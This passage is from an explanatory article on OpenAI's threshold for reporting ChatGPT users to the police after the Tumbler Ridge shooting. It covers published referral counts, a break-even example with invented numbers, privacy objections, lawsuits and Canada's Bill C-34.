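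Referrals can also be slow. The man started writing to ChatGPT about the breakup in March, and local police received the messages in May. In one message he set a deadline of the end of the month, so a delay that long could have made the referral useless.

### Two hundred referrals, out of how many?

OpenAI has since reported making more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. It gave no baseline for comparison, as Rijo points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). It also gave no breakdown, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), so it is unclear how many of the referrals concerned violence. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page has other counts, mostly of requests from governments.

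| What OpenAI counts | Period in 2026 | Number |
|---|---|---:|
| Government requests for user data other than content | January–June | 620 |
| Government requests for content | January–June | 146 |
| Emergency requests from governments | January–June | 28 |
| Child safety reports to a US clearing house | January–June | 126,597 |
| Referrals to law enforcement | July–September | Over 200 |
| Accounts reviewed for violence but not referred | – | Not published |

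Emergency requests can't replace referrals, because the authorities have to know about a danger before they can ask for data. OpenAI's policy lets it give data to a government that requests it if OpenAI believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury.

The last row matters most for judging the threshold. One known miss shows that the threshold can fail, but whether a lower one would be better depends on how many similar accounts belonged to people who never hurt anyone.

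Suppose, with invented numbers, that preventing one attack is worth 10,000 mistaken police inquiries, and that the police would prevent a quarter of the attacks they were warned about. Referring every account of a certain kind is worthwhile if there are fewer than 2,500 harmless accounts for each future attacker. OpenAI's threshold was much too high if there were 500, but it was right not to refer these accounts if there were 50,000, even though one of those decisions ended terribly. The single miss the public knows about is consistent with either number.

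Hindsight also distorts the judgement, because people who know how a case ended tend to find the early signs more obvious than they were. A missed attacker becomes news around the world, while nobody hears about the thousands of users whom reviewers correctly left alone. If a company changes its referral threshold only after publicised misses, the threshold will keep falling, whether or not the extra referrals prevent anything.

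Geist (2026) argues in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* that we should judge OpenAI by its process and whether it followed that process properly. This guards against hindsight, but it isn't enough, because reviewers can follow a bad rule faithfully. Someone also has to test the rule, which requires the missing counts and follow-up on each referral. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027.

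### The case for and against a lower threshold

Solomon said that Canadians expect AI companies to escalate credible warning signs "in a timely and responsible way", as Bloomberg Law's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026) reported. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said OpenAI had the opportunity to prevent the attack.

The main advantage of a lower reporting threshold is that it can give the police more time. If they are warned months before any violence, they might be able to involve a family or a health service, but they have few options once an attack is imminent. An attack also does irreversible harm, which is usually far worse than a mistaken police visit. But nobody knows whether a referral in June 2025 would have prevented this attack. The police might have visited, found no grounds to act and closed the case.

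Geist's main objection is about privacy. A duty to report what users write in private would encourage companies to monitor them more closely, and he expects the same standard to spread to text messages, emails and stored documents. If the threshold for reporting is too low, people who have done nothing wrong could face police investigations or worse. A visit from armed officers could be frightening for someone writing a crime novel, and dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis. Some people with violent thoughts might also stop discussing them, or move to a service that doesn't check for them.

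More referrals would also take up limited police time. Because attackers are so rare, most of the additional referrals would concern harmless people, and officers might investigate each one less thoroughly. If the share of attacks police prevent in the example above fell from a quarter to a tenth, the break-even point would fall from 2,500 harmless accounts per attacker to 1,000. OpenAI's reviewers may already be overloaded, since Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that can't keep up.

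Some responses fall between doing nothing and reporting a user to the police. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that when a user's recent chats showed warning signs of violence, ChatGPT would be more careful with information that could be misused. The company is also working with mental health and violence prevention experts on ways to intervene earlier. Such measures can apply to many more people than referrals can, because a mistake affects the user much less, but they may do little to stop someone determined to cause harm.

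### Lawsuits, an inquiry and Bill C-34

Survivors and others have sued OpenAI and Altman. Thirty new plaintiffs brought the total to 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. British Columbia filed its own suit in a San Francisco federal court on 21 September. It seeks damages and an order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence.

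The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said that OpenAI had refused to share the user's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). The provincial privacy commissioner has also had trouble getting information. According to *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (The Canadian Press, 2026), the commissioner's office asked for details in February, opened an investigation in June and ordered OpenAI to produce documents in September. OpenAI has asked a court to review the order. The investigation concerns how ChatGPT used personal information and whether its responses could have influenced behavior, which is separate from the decision not to call the police.

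Journalists published some of the conversations in September, and the federal government said they raised serious questions (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*). Without the full record available to the reviewers in June 2025, outsiders can't properly assess whether the reviewers applied the old standard reasonably.

Canada's government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026. If a user expresses an intention to commit an act that could cause death or serious injury, a chatbot would have to immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service where they can reach a human being. This requirement might not cover every case like this one, because a user can describe violent scenarios without expressing an intention to carry them out. The bill's duties for chatbot services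 don't include notifying the police.

The bill's text, on the Parliament of Canada website, also requires each operator to send a new regulator a digital safety plan and publish a version of it. The plan must describe the criteria, "if any", that the operator uses to decide whether to notify the police about someone who may seriously harm another person, so an operator with no criteria could still comply. It must also give the number of notifications, though the public version must leave out anything that could prejudice an investigation. These requirements are close to what Geist asked for.

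Sharma welcomed the bill in June but said it fell short of what the province wanted, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). In September she asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to hold AI companies accountable. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reported that by 5 December, a House of Commons committee had one day of public testimony left and expected to consider amendments in the new year.

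As drafted, the bill doesn't explicitly require operators to count the accounts they reviewed but didn't refer. The government could add that requirement without another act of Parliament, because the bill lets regulations specify further information for the plans. Regulations could also prescribe how chatbot services must respond when a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and that power might be broad enough to include a duty to notify the police.
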